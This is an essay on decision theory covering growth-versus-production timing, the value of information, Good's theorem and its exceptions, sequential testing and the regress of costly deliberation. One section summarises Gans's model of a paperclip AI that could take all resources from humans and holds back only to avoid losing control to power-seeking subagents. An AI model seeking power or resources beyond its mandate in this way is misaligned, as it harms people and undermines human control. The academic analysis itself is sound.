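Another solution is a bounded utility function. Suppose the machine's utility counts only its first million paperclips, its stock of resources grows by 10 per cent a year, and it faces a yearly risk of 5 per cent. Waiting for ever is no longer attractive, because a larger stock eventually adds almost nothing while the danger continues. If the machine can switch from growth to production only once, its best date is year 106. That plan has an expected output of about 2,850 paperclips, against 20 for starting at once, but the machine has only a one-in-200 chance of surviving to the switch.

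With a limit of a thousand paperclips, the best date is year 37, and the chance of getting there is 16 per cent. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds 23 years. A limit therefore produces a best date, but that date depends on a number the designer may have chosen only because it was large. If there is no danger, a limit does not determine a best date, because the machine will reach its million whenever it starts. Every date is then equally good, and the machine is in the same position as the agent with the button.

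The machine could also commit to a date. This is simple, and any date is better than none. But a date a year later would have been better still, and the machine will notice this when the day comes. The commitment therefore has to be irreversible, which also prevents the machine from responding if it learns something important.

An artificial end date also distorts the plan. Koopmans considered stopping the calculation after a century and found that this produced an "irrational and arbitrary pile-up of consumption" near the end, while the capital stock ran down to zero. This happens because the calculation ignores everything after the end date, even though the date was chosen only to get an answer.

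A machine that is unsure of its end date can also hedge. For example, if it uses a tenth of its stock for production from the first day and reinvests the rest, it will have made about 2,330 paperclips by year 85. If it then switches entirely to production in year 90 and lasts until year 100, its total will be 36,600. That is 45 per cent of what the pure plan would yield, but the machine will have made some paperclips whenever it ends. A machine that maximises the expected number of paperclips will hedge this way only if an early end is fairly likely.

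### Plants and wasps

Every year, many living things solve the version of this problem that has an end date. An annual plant can use the products of photosynthesis to grow more leaves and roots or to make seeds, and winter will kill it either way. *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited* (Cohen, 1971) calculated the division that gives the most seed in a season of known length. The plant should put everything into growth until a certain date, then switch entirely to reproduction.

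Colonies of annual social insects, such as many wasps, face the same choice. Workers gather food and help the colony grow, but only new queens and males leave descendants. *Modeling social insect populations II* (Macevicz and Oster, 1976) predicted a similar switch. As *Workers, sexuals, or both?* (Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke, 2009) describes it, the colony first grows exponentially and then devotes all its resources to reproduction.

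A thesis on the same subject, *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, finds that if returns do not diminish, the colony should invest in growth until about one generation before the end of the season. This is close to the machine's rule, since a stock growing at rate g multiplies by about 2.7 in time 1/g.

A wasp colony can follow this rule without forecasting anything. Colonies that switched at a bad time left fewer descendants, so natural selection has in effect set the date through a very large number of failures. The date is a kind of prior, and it can be wrong. It suits the seasons in which the colony's ancestors lived, so the colony may do badly when the seasons change.

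Real colonies don't always switch abruptly from producing workers to producing reproductives. In several species, colonies produce both for part of the season, which biologists usually interpret as a hedge against variation in season length or food supply. A lineage that leaves no offspring in one year dies out however well it did before, so a strategy that occasionally yields no offspring eventually fails even if its average is high. The paperclip machine lacks this reason to hedge because it maximizes its average number of paperclips across possible futures, where a huge total in one future can make up for zeros in many others.

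### Waiting for a faster computer

Sometimes an agent can benefit from growth without doing any of the work. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered an astronomer with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the calculation would take N months on a computer bought today, and the astronomer waits s months before buying one, it will finish after

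s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. For short calculations, waiting only causes delay. The threshold is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, and anything longer than that will finish sooner if the astronomer waits. The best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the calculation always takes 26 months.

For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months if started now should start after a year's wait. It then finishes in 38 months, including the wait, which saves just over three months. A calculation of 1,000 months should start after about eight years, which cuts the total time from 83 years to ten.

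The 26 months are again 1/g, where g is the growth rate of computing speed. But the astronomer won't wait forever here, because the goal is to finish a job of fixed size as early as possible. Once the job would take only 26 months to run, waiting another month shortens the run by less than a month.

Other scientists took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites it in discussing a parallel computer built for a single research project, and notes that processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since the computer was finished. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same calculation but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

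By 2022 the growth had slowed. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) compares the limit to a wall that is soft at first and gets harder, and predicts high but gradually falling growth for perhaps another 20 years. The 26-month threshold therefore no longer holds as a general rule. If speed doubles every 36 months, the threshold is 52 months, and the astronomer with the 41.2-month calculation would finish three and a half months later by waiting a year than by starting at once.

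A wrong forecast does the astronomer little harm. The astronomer can watch computer prices while waiting, and can stop waiting on any day. Even if computers do not improve at all, a year's wait loses the astronomer only that year. But the paperclip machine that ends in year 85 learns that its forecast was wrong only when it has no time left to produce.

### When growth requires agents that the producer cannot control

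So far the machine has owned everything it builds. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) considers a paperclip-making AI that might lose control of its own expansion. Gans's model has no property rights, and a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. The AI starts with no power but can spend resources to gain some. If overtaking the next-strongest human always takes fewer resources than that human has, the AI continues until it has taken everything.

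Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would use all the resources it could get, including the paperclip maker's, to become still more powerful, and the maker would be too weak to stop it. The maker foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on.

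The maker would still employ a research AI, because that AI does not gain power and the maker can withhold resources from it. The research AI would not switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason as the maker. So the maker prepares by improving its methods but not by seizing resources, and Gans concludes that humans would have nothing to fear from the maker.

The maker might try to avoid the problem by building a specialist whose only goal is to gather resources and hand them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough. It would also expect to be of no use once it finished, so it would have a reason to keep going.

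A more serious objection is that an AI may be able to improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. Gans accepts that the argument would then fail, but leaves open whether such an AI is possible. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same difficulty in agents that would like to rewrite themselves but cannot prove that the result will be trustworthy.

The refusal also depends on the maker being practically certain to lose control if it expands. Suppose it would produce 81,000 paperclips if it expanded and kept control, none if it expanded and lost control, and 100 if it stayed small. Expanding then has the higher expected output if the chance of keeping control is better than about one in 810. A maker that values every paperclip equally would expand at those odds, but one that wanted only 100 paperclips would gain nothing by expanding.

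## A factory deciding whether to run another test

A paperclip factory has to choose a process for its next batch. Process A always makes 100 clips. Process B is new, and the factory estimates a 0.4 probability that it will work and make 200 clips. If B doesn't work, it will make none. B's expected output is 0.4 × 200 = 80 clips, so the factory should run A if it has to choose now.

The factory could also test B first. The exact value of this kind of preparation is called the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it.

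### What a test is worth

A perfect test would always reveal whether B works. The factory would then make 200 clips with B if it works (probability 0.4) and 100 with A if it doesn't (probability 0.6), for an average of 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140. That is 40 more than the factory makes without testing, so perfect information is worth 40 clips.

Suppose instead that the test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not B works. B can pass because it works and the test is right (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), or because it doesn't work and the test is wrong (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), so the chance of a pass is 0.44. If B passes, the probability that it works is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Its expected output is then about 145.5 clips, so the factory runs B. If B fails, the probability that it works is 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, so the factory runs A. The factory's average output with the test is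 0.44 × 145.5 + 0.56 × 100 = 120 clips, so the test adds 20 clips on average.

A test that is right only 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the factory will run A whatever the result. The chance of a pass is 0.22 + 0.27 = 0.49, and a pass raises the probability that B works from 0.40 to 0.22/0.49, or 0.449. B's expected output is then 89.8 clips, still less than A's 100.

If the tests err independently of each other, two passes raise the probability to 0.1210/0.2425, or 0.499. B is still worse than A by a fifth of a clip, so two tests are also worth nothing. After three passes the probability is 0.0666/0.1212, or 0.549, and B is better by 9.8 clips. All three tests pass about 12 per cent of the time, so together they are worth 0.121 × 9.8, or about 1.2 clips.

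| Tests of B | Chance that B passes them all | Probability that B works if it does | B's expected output then | Value of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 55% accurate | 49% | 0.449 | 89.8 | 0 |
| Two, 55% accurate | 24% | 0.499 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Three, 55% accurate | 12% | 0.549 | 109.8 | 1.2 |
| One, 80% accurate | 44% | 0.727 | 145.5 | 20 |
| One, perfect | 40% | 1 | 200 | 40 |

### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

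None of these values is negative, and the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, they never can be. His theorem concerns an agent that can either choose an act now or make a free observation first. Observing first gives at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, and a higher one if some possible result would make a different act better.

To prove it, let P(s, e) be the probability that the world is in state s and the observation has result e, and let U(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s. The two expected utilities are

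choosing now: max over a of Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s)

choosing afterwards: Σₑ [ max over a of Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s) ]

An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, and the best such act is a\*. An agent that waits can pick a different act for each result. For every result, its pick is at least as good as a\*, because a\* is still available. Summing over the results gives the theorem.

The 80 per cent test makes the comparison concrete. Each entry below is the contribution of one test result to the average output.

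| Result | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 44 | 64 |
| Fail | 56 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Without the test, the factory gets the larger of the two totals, which is 100. With it, the factory gets the larger number in each row, for a total of 64 + 56 = 120.

The idea is older than Good's note. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces a version of the theorem to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

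### When a free test is worth refusing

The proof assumes that observing changes only the agent's beliefs. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tells Abbott he knows it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. The assumption also fails for a factory that wears out process B by testing it.

The agent must also be certain that it will interpret the result correctly. Suppose the factory's engineers treat any pass as proof that B works. After a pass on the 55 per cent test they run B, which contributes 44 clips to the average, whereas A would contribute 49. Running the free test therefore lowers their average by 5 clips. They would lose nothing by running the 80 per cent test, because a pass on that test does justify running B. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that nobody should be certain of updating correctly,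 since a stroke could prevent it, for instance, and that an agent with such doubts can therefore have good reason to refuse free evidence.

Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, gives a similar example from driving. A truck in the next lane brakes, which seems to open a gap. A driver moves over without considering that the truck may be braking for a hidden car cutting in. This driver would have been safer not noticing the truck. Xu proves that observing can have negative value if the driver ignores what the observation implies about the hidden car, but never if the driver takes that into account.

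Some philosophers think that free evidence can mislead even an agent that updates perfectly. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the position to three neighbouring ones, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the glance favours "even" when the true position is odd, and likewise favours "odd" when it is even. Suppose a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and returns a dollar if it wins. The viewer will sensibly buy neither bet before looking, but will always buy the losing one afterwards.

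One objection is that a viewer who knows the evidence is "52 to 54" can work out that the hand is at 53, since only that position gives this evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that the viewer can't tell exactly which positions the glance has ruled out. They accept that this is disputed, but think it is enough to show that the theorem is not a platitude.

In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das reaches a similar result with someone who is 99 per cent sure that a wall is red and otherwise thinks it is white under red light. The wall will look red either way. If looking gives this person the evidence "the wall is red" in both cases, they will become certain that it is red even if it is white. They can avoid this by counting only "the wall looks red" as evidence, but they must then give up the attractive idea that people can learn a wall's colour just by seeing it. A factory can easily make a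 similar change. If it records "the light turned green" instead of "B works", and knows how often the light turns green in each case, the theorem applies.

The best-known exception comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and a visible $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the news of it would be, recommends taking only the closed box. But if the predictor offers a free look inside first, and is just as reliable for people who get this offer, the evidential agent refuses. It would take both boxes whatever it saw, so accepting the look would be evidence that the closed box is empty.

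Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about, the agent takes both boxes anyway and has no reason to avoid looking. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory, provided that the information is free and tells the agent only about the state of the world. But *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which the causal agent should refuse free information too. A predictor has put $1 in a black box if it expected the agent to check whether it was raining, and otherwise $2 in a white box. An agent that thinks both predictions equally likely can take the white box without checking and expect $1 on average. If it checks, it will become confident that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which was worth only 50 cents in expectation beforehand. It switches boxes whatever the weather, because it learns that it checked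 as well as whether it is raining.

Testing can reduce the factory's output even without a predictor, if other people can see whether it has tested. Suppose a customer who can use only clips made by process A will bring wire for 30 extra clips, but only if the factory is sure to run A. A factory that hasn't tested is sure to run A, so the customer brings the wire and the factory makes 130 clips. A factory that has openly run the free 80 per cent test has a 44 per cent chance of running B, so the customer stays away and the factory averages 120 clips. If it could run the test in secret, it would average 136.8. The loss therefore comes from the customer's knowledge of the test, and Good's proof doesn't cover an observation that changes what others do. As Neth notes, Good also pointed out in 1974 that the argument doesn't extend to deciding whether somebody else should learn more.

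Even where Good's theorem holds, it doesn't justify always accepting free evidence. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and postpone its choice. If it accepts every time, it never acts. The theorem compares acting now with observing once and then acting, so it doesn't cover an agent that never acts.

### Why weak tests look worthless one at a time

The usual calculation of the value of information starts from the factory's present probabilities, adds one more observation, and assumes that the factory will then choose. A factory that uses this calculation to decide when to stop testing follows a myopic rule, because it values each test as if it were the last. Suppose each 55 per cent test uses enough wire to make a tenth of a clip. Under the myopic rule, the factory values the next test at nothing and rejects it, even though three tests together would use 0.3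 clips' worth of wire and are worth 1.2 clips.

The same thing happens if the factory buys one test and can choose its accuracy. If it follows the verdict of a test with accuracy a, its average gain over running A is

200 × 0.4a − 100 × [0.4a + 0.6(1 − a)] = 100a − 60

This is negative when the test's accuracy is below 60 per cent, so the factory would ignore the result and the test would be worth nothing. Above 60 per cent, each additional percentage point of accuracy is worth one clip.

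The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version in 1984. Under their conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. So unless information is useless, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that agents therefore do not buy small quantities of information, and that demand for it jumps as the price falls.

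Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible results. They also assumed that the probabilities of the results change smoothly as the information improves from nothing, and that the agent has a best choice that does not jump when the information first becomes slightly useful.

The result can fail when these conditions do. If the factory thought B had an even chance of working, A and B would tie at 100 clips, and even the slightest evidence would help it choose between them. Each percentage point of accuracy above 50 would be worth one clip from the start. The result also fails for a test that has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing. Knowing the truth is worth 40 clips because it can change the factory's choice, so this test is worth 1 per cent of that, or 0.4 clips.

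This last case helps explain a disagreement about how general the result is. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and lets the agent choose the most useful experiment of each size. The first bit of information is then always worth something, and each further bit adds no more value than the one before. If the agent instead gets the least useful experiment of each size, the first bit is almost always worthless. A factory that can choose its tests should therefore look for tests that are occasionally decisive, but many factories have to use the weak tests available.

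The increase does not continue for ever in the factory's case either. About a hundred of the 55 per cent tests would together be worth roughly 25 clips, and no number of them can be worth more than 40.

### Planning backwards from the last test

Planning the whole sequence of tests, starting from the end, avoids myopia. Abraham Wald developed the theory during and after the Second World War. A standard example in Wald (1950), *Statistical Decision Functions*, is a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods with an unknown proportion of defects, when inspecting every item would cost too much. The buyer can inspect in stages and use the results of each stage to decide whether and how to continue.

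Suppose each 55 per cent test now uses up half a clip and the factory can run at most three. The factory starts with the case where it has already seen two passes. A third test would then have an even chance of a pass, which would be worth 9.8 clips, so the test is worth 4.9 clips, or 4.4 after subtracting the half clip it uses. After one pass, a second test has a 49.5 per cent chance of another pass, so it is worth 0.495 × 4.4 − 0.5, or about 1.7 clips. The first test has a 49 per cent chance of a pass, so it is worth 0.49 × 1.7 − 0.5, or about 0.3 clips.

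The factory should therefore start testing and stop at the first fail. Running all three tests together would cost 1.5 clips, more than the 1.2 they are worth. Running them in sequence costs only 0.87 on average, because the factory often stops early. (Wald noted that observing one thing at a time can be impractical when each observation is slow, as it often is in agriculture.)

If the factory can run as many tests as it likes, the best plan is to continue until either passes outnumber fails by seven, and then run B, or fails outnumber passes by three, and then run A. This takes about 19 tests on average. They use up 9.6 clips and raise expected output by 13.2, a net gain of 3.6. Under the myopic rule, the factory would run no tests. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, solved problems of this kind explicitly, with two possible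 acts and a fixed loss per observation.

Backward planning removes the myopia, but the calculation can grow very quickly. With 20 new processes, there are more than a million possible sets of uninspected processes, and a complete plan needs a decision for each combination of set and best result so far.

### When one number for each process is enough

For one important class of problems, a much simpler calculation gives exactly the same answer. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines Pandora facing several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize. She can pay to open them one at a time and finally keeps the best prize she has found. Each box has a reservation price, the sure prize that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening that one box. If there is no delay, the reservation price z of a box with prize x and opening cost c satisfies

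c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

Suppose the factory can inspect B perfectly for 10 clips. Then 10 = 0.4 × (200 − z), so B's reservation price is 175. A third process, C, makes 150 clips with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. Inspecting it also takes 10 clips, so its reservation price is 137.5. The factory should inspect B first, even though C has a higher expected output, 120 clips against 80. Starting with B yields an average of 148 clips after subtracting the clips used for inspection, compared with 144 for starting with C. This is because the factory can stop if it finds that B works, but would still gain on average from inspecting B after finding that C works.

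Weitzman's own example is surprising in the same way. A research project that costs less, finishes sooner and has a higher expected reward than the alternative should still be tried second, because the alternative has a small chance of a much larger reward.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a quick way to calculate the value of the whole search without subtracting inspection costs or tracing every path. The method caps each prize at its reservation price and takes the expected maximum of the capped prizes. For the factory, this gives 0.4 × 175 + 0.6 × (0.8 × 137.5 + 0.2 × 100) = 148.

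A reservation price is myopic because it is based only on the value of opening one box and then stopping. It still gives the best plan here because one inspection reveals everything about a box and nothing about the others. The weak tests of B are different because each one changes the value of the next.

Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". For example, it does not cover abandoning a research project halfway or collecting rewards while searching. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) does extend reservation prices to searchers who learn about the prizes as they go, for a large class of learning rules.

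*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the rule can also fail if Pandora may take a box without opening it. Suppose the factory has only A and C, and inspecting C reduces output by 25 clips. C's reservation price is then 118.75, more than A's 100, so a factory following Weitzman's rule inspects C. It makes 115 clips on average, but would average 120 if it ran C without inspection.

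### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these methods need the prior and the accuracy of the tests. If the factory gives up 10 clips for a test that it believes is 80 per cent accurate but is actually 65 per cent accurate, it gains 5 clips from the test, for a net loss of 5. It could check the accuracy by trying the test on machines whose condition it already knows. But deciding how much to check would require a prior over possible accuracies, and the circularity problem would return one level up.

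The factory also has to know how the tests' errors are related. If all three 55 per cent tests share the same fault and always agree, the second and third add nothing to the first, which is worthless by itself.

A pessimistic prior can go uncorrected here, as with the machine that never studies. If the factory gives B only a 10 per cent chance of working, passing the 80 per cent test would raise this to only 31 per cent, so the factory won't pay for the test. Backward planning helps if several cheap tests are available, but it uses the same prior.

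Possibilities that nobody has thought of create a deeper difficulty. Wald described the set of possible hypotheses as "a datum of the decision problem", meaning that whoever states the problem has to supply it. A hypothesis outside the set has a probability of zero, and no observation can raise it. Suppose that B passes and fails the 55 per cent test alternately, a hundred times in a row. An engineer would suspect something odd, perhaps a fault that appears only on every other run. But the factory has considered only "B works" and "B doesn't", and an equal number of passes and fails leaves the odds between them where they began. Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos showing that overlooking possibilities in this way can also make free evidence harmful.

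The factory could reserve some probability for "something else", so that it is not certain its list is complete. But to work out what a test is worth, it would also need to know how likely a pass is if something else is true, and how many clips each process would make in that case.

Finally, the method assumes that the calculation is free. A few multiplications cost a factory almost nothing, but a plan for 20 interacting processes might cost more than the tests. The factory would then have to decide how much planning to do, which again threatens a regress. Computer scientists use a related quantity, the value of computation, to judge whether planning is worth its cost.

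### A limit that needs no forecast of the tests

The factory can avoid several of these difficulties by using the value of perfect information, which is 40 clips. No series of tests can raise its expected output by more than that, because a factory that knew the truth about B could do at least as well in every case. If the tests are expected to use up more than 40 clips' worth of production, the factory can reject them without knowing how accurate they are or planning their order. The same limit applies to any calculation whose only use is to help choose between A and B.

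The 40-clip limit applies to expected spending from the present moment on, and it changes as the factory learns. For these two processes, the limit is 100p clips when the probability p that B works is below one half, and 100(1 − p) clips when p is above one half. After two passes on the weak test, the limit is almost 50 clips, because the factory is now more uncertain about which process is better. A factory that started with a fixed testing budget of 40 clips might therefore stop testing while more tests were still worthwhile.

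The smaller of 100p and 100(1 − p) is never above 50, so a factory that doesn't trust its prior can use 50 clips as the limit instead. If it is also unsure how many clips B might make, it can use A's output of 100 clips as a safer limit. The better process never makes more than the two processes together, so an informed factory's average output is at most the sum of their averages. An uninformed factory can already get the larger average, so perfect information can't be worth more than the smaller one, which is never above 100 clips, however many B might make. For example, if the factory realises that B has a 5 per cent chance of making 1,000 clips, and reduces its other probabilities in proportion, the limit rises from 40 to 57.

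The limit also depends on how much production the choice affects. If the factory will use the chosen process for a thousand batches, perfect information is worth 40,000 clips, and the 80 per cent test is worth 20,000.

The value of information also depends on the available actions. In Whitmeyer (2026), *Making Information More Valuable*, a doctor treating an injured hand can do nothing or apply a cast, and is undecided between them, so any information helps. If the doctor can also prescribe gentle exercises, which are reasonable for a wide range of diagnoses, slight evidence no longer changes the treatment, so it is worthless. Adding surgery, which is best only when a displaced fracture is very likely, never makes information less valuable. For the factory, a new process that always made 110 clips would reduce the value of perfect information about B from 40 to 36.

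But the limit of 100 clips applies only to research that helps the factory choose between A and B. If testing B might suggest a third process that makes 10,000 clips, the test could be worth far more, and the factory cannot put a limit on that value without estimating what it might discover.

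## A firm deciding how carefully to decide

The factory in the last case paid for its tests, but its calculations were free. A real firm also has to pay analysts to do the calculations, and its market may change while they work. The firm therefore has to decide how carefully to decide, and making that decision well takes effort too.

The economist Frank Knight saw the difficulty in 1921, writing that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), the philosopher Thorstad thinks most philosophers will find this uncomfortably close to a paradox. In 1964 the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt described the same situation more mildly, as an "optimally imperfect decision". A firm makes such a decision if it refines its calculations until the cost of refining them a little further equals the extra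 profit it expects from doing so. This applies Omohundro's resource balance principle to thinking.

### How long to analyse a decision

Baumol and Quandt believed that one could "easily formulate" this condition. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, the economist Conlisk (1996) objected that they had not presented a model of an optimally imperfect decision, and that few economists had done so since.

In the model that Conlisk sketched, a firm wants to choose X, which could be its output, so as to make its payoff Π(X) large. The best choice is X\*, but finding it exactly would take far too much effort. The firm can use a rule of thumb for free, or it can spend T units of effort, at a cost of C each, to get closer to X\*. Its eventual choice, X(T), also depends partly on chance, because nobody can predict exactly where a piece of thinking will lead. The firm now has two problems:

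P: choose X to maximise Π(X)

F(P): choose T to maximise E{Π[X(T)]} − C × T

P is the problem of finding the perfect decision. The operation F adds the cost of deliberation to a problem, so F(P) is the problem of choosing how much effort to spend on approximating that decision.

Suppose a firm sets its output every week, and its profit is $1,000 minus the square of its error in tonnes. If it repeats last week's output, its squared error averages 400. T hours of analysis reduce that average to 400/(1 + T), and each hour costs $4.

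| Hours of analysis | Average loss from the wrong output | Cost of analysis | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | $0 | $600 |
| 4 | $80 | $16 | $904 |
| 9 | $40 | $36 | $924 |
| 19 | $20 | $76 | $904 |
| 99 | $4 | $396 | $600 |

The best choice is nine hours of analysis, at which point a little more would gain exactly as much as it costs. The firm still gets its output wrong by about six tonnes in a typical week. Analysing for 99 hours would reduce the error to about two tonnes, but the firm would earn no more than if it had done no analysis.

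### How the regress starts

To find the nine hours, the firm needs to know how quickly analysis reduces its errors, and then it has to solve F(P). F(P) doesn't count the effort this takes. Conlisk asks why a decision maker who cannot find the best answer to P should be able to find the best answer to F(P), which will often be more complicated. If the firm counts the effort of solving F(P), it gets a third problem, F(F(P)), or F²(P) for short, which is how much effort to spend on deciding how much effort to spend. Solving that problem takes effort too, so the series P, F(P), F²(P), ... never ends.

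The statistician Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as one more act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1975 the economist Sidney Winter thought that an optimisation that accounted for its own costs might run into the logical difficulties of self-reference. Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." But most economists ignored the problem, and in 1996 Conlisk could find only three papers that discussed it in any detail.

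The same obstacle arises for artificial agents. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) considers an agent that subtracts a penalty for the effort of evaluating a policy from the policy's utility. Finding the best policy by this new measure also takes effort, so the agent needs a further correction, and then another. According to the paper, such reasoning can help with some tasks, such as allocating resources in advance, but cannot give an adequate account of agents with limited resources.

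Conlisk advises economists who model firms to stop at F(P), because P and F(P) are sensible questions about behaviour, whereas F²(P) is already "overly convoluted" and the later problems are worse. The firm in the table could also safely stop there. It loses only $20 if it does four or 19 hours of analysis instead of nine. A firm whose guess is already between four and 19 hours can therefore gain at most $20 by solving F(P) more accurately, and five hours of work on F(P) would use up that gain. The original choice of output had $400 at stake, so the stakes fall quickly from one level to the next.

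However, this happens only because each hour of analysis brings some benefit. Suppose instead that the analysis takes 90 hours, is useless until it is complete, and then gives exactly the right output. A firm that finishes earns $640. One that gives up after 89 hours earns $244, which is $396 less. If the analysis takes 110 hours, the firm should not begin, because it would finish with only $560. In this case, the decision about how long to think matters almost as much as the decision the thinking is for, and a firm that stops at F(P) with a rough guess may lose a lot. The firm can find out which kind of analysis it faces only by doing some of the thinking it was advised to skip.

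A firm that faces similar decisions every week could also find a good value of T by trial and error, without solving F(P). Conlisk considers this as a justification for models in which firms make optimally imperfect decisions, but thinks it works only under delicate conditions. The decisions must stay difficult enough for thinking to remain costly, the best amount of thinking must be the same each time, and the firm must find that amount.

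Trial and error can also be slow. If the firm's errors follow a normal distribution, it would need about 160 weeks at four hours and another 160 at nine to be reasonably sure which is better. It would lose little in the meantime because the two are so close. But a firm that makes the decision only once cannot learn this way.

### When a regress is harmless

An endless series of questions can be harmless. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that an act cannot owe its intelligence to intelligent planning beforehand, because that planning would need intelligent planning of its own, and so on forever. He thought this made the theory absurd. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that the same reasoning would make much of game theory absurd. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows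 that every player knows them, and so on without end. But they can also define common knowledge without mentioning infinity, and nobody rejects the idea because of the endless version.

Mongin therefore calls a regress vicious only if it fails to converge. A regress of decisions converges if, after some level, every further level gives the same recommendation. Suppose an hour of thinking costs the firm $500 instead of $4. Analysis is then never worth its cost, so the answer to F(P) is to repeat last week's output. The answer to F²(P) and every higher level is the same, because more thinking could only confirm it at a cost, so the firm can ignore the regress even though it is infinite.

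### The firm that pays programmers

Mongin then describes a firm whose regress does not converge. Its only input is labour, so its best output depends on the wage. It employs programmers to work out that output, and pays them the same wage as everyone else. The firm first looks for the most profitable rule for setting output at each possible wage, ignoring what it pays the programmers. It then includes that cost and looks again. But the second search also requires programming, the cost of which it has to include in a third search, and so on.

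A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the wage is either $10 or $20 an hour. At the low wage, the firm earns $500 if it makes 100 units and $420 if it makes 60. At the high wage, it earns $120 if it makes 100 units and $200 if it makes 60. Programmers need three hours to implement a rule that adjusts output to the wage, and one hour to implement a rule that keeps output fixed.

| Rule | Profit at the low wage | Profit at the high wage |
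|---|---|---|
| 100 units at the low wage, 60 at the high wage | 500 − 30 = $470 | 200 − 60 = $140 |
| Always 100 units | 500 − 10 = $490 | 120 − 20 = $100 |
| Always 60 units | 420 − 10 = $410 | 200 − 20 = $180 |

If the firm ignores the cost of programming, the rule that varies with the wage is best. Once it counts that cost, "always 100" is better when the wage is low and "always 60" is better when the wage is high. But now the firm's choice of rule varies with the wage. If a varying choice costs more to implement at this level too, the firm can save money at the next level by replacing it with a fixed one. The same problem recurs at every later level.

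Mongin's general result assumes that a rule costs more to implement the more distinct decisions it includes. Under that assumption, the regress fails to converge at every wage unless the best first-level rule already sets the same output whatever the wage. A firm that should vary its output with the wage therefore never reaches a rule that survives the next round of calculation.

In the example, the firm makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high wage however many levels it considers. Only the rule behind the output keeps changing, which matters little to a manager who cares only about output. Mongin mentions that one could define convergence by the final decisions instead of the rules, but thinks this less plausible. The example converges at once by that weaker standard.

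The output itself can change if some outputs take longer to plan than others. If programmers needed 12 hours to plan for 100 units and one hour for 60, then at the low wage the firm would earn $380 by producing 100 units and $410 by producing 60, so it would switch to 60.

Mongin also admits that the result depends on a special feature of the model, that one wage affects the cost of every level. The result would still hold if the firm used a different kind of programmer for each level, as long as their wages all rose and fell together. But it would "completely change in character" if the wage did not affect all the costs at once.

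### Three defences of optimising

Mongin concludes that it can sometimes be irrational to optimise, and answers three objections, one of which is that the regress is irrelevant. Mongin replies that a decision principle should be reflectively coherent, meaning that it should give the same answer when applied to its own use as when applied to the original problem. A government that tried to spread tolerance by killing intolerant people would fail a similar test, because its methods would undermine its aim. An agent has a good reason to drop a principle in situations where it isn't reflectively coherent.

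This is persuasive if one is asking whether optimising is rational. It is less persuasive against economists who only want to predict what firms will do, and Mongin accepts that they may be able to ignore the question.

Another objection is that nobody can think through infinitely many levels, so the later levels don't matter for real decisions. Mongin answers that the levels need not be steps anyone takes, and that even infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough. The second point doesn't help a firm, because its programmers and computers can't work ever faster without limit.

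Mongin has a better argument about the economist who describes the firm. Suppose the economist says that firms optimise up to some level and no further. If firms don't optimise above that level, the economist's theory is no longer a theory of optimisation. If they optimise there unknowingly, the economist has to specify the costs at those levels, and the regress returns.

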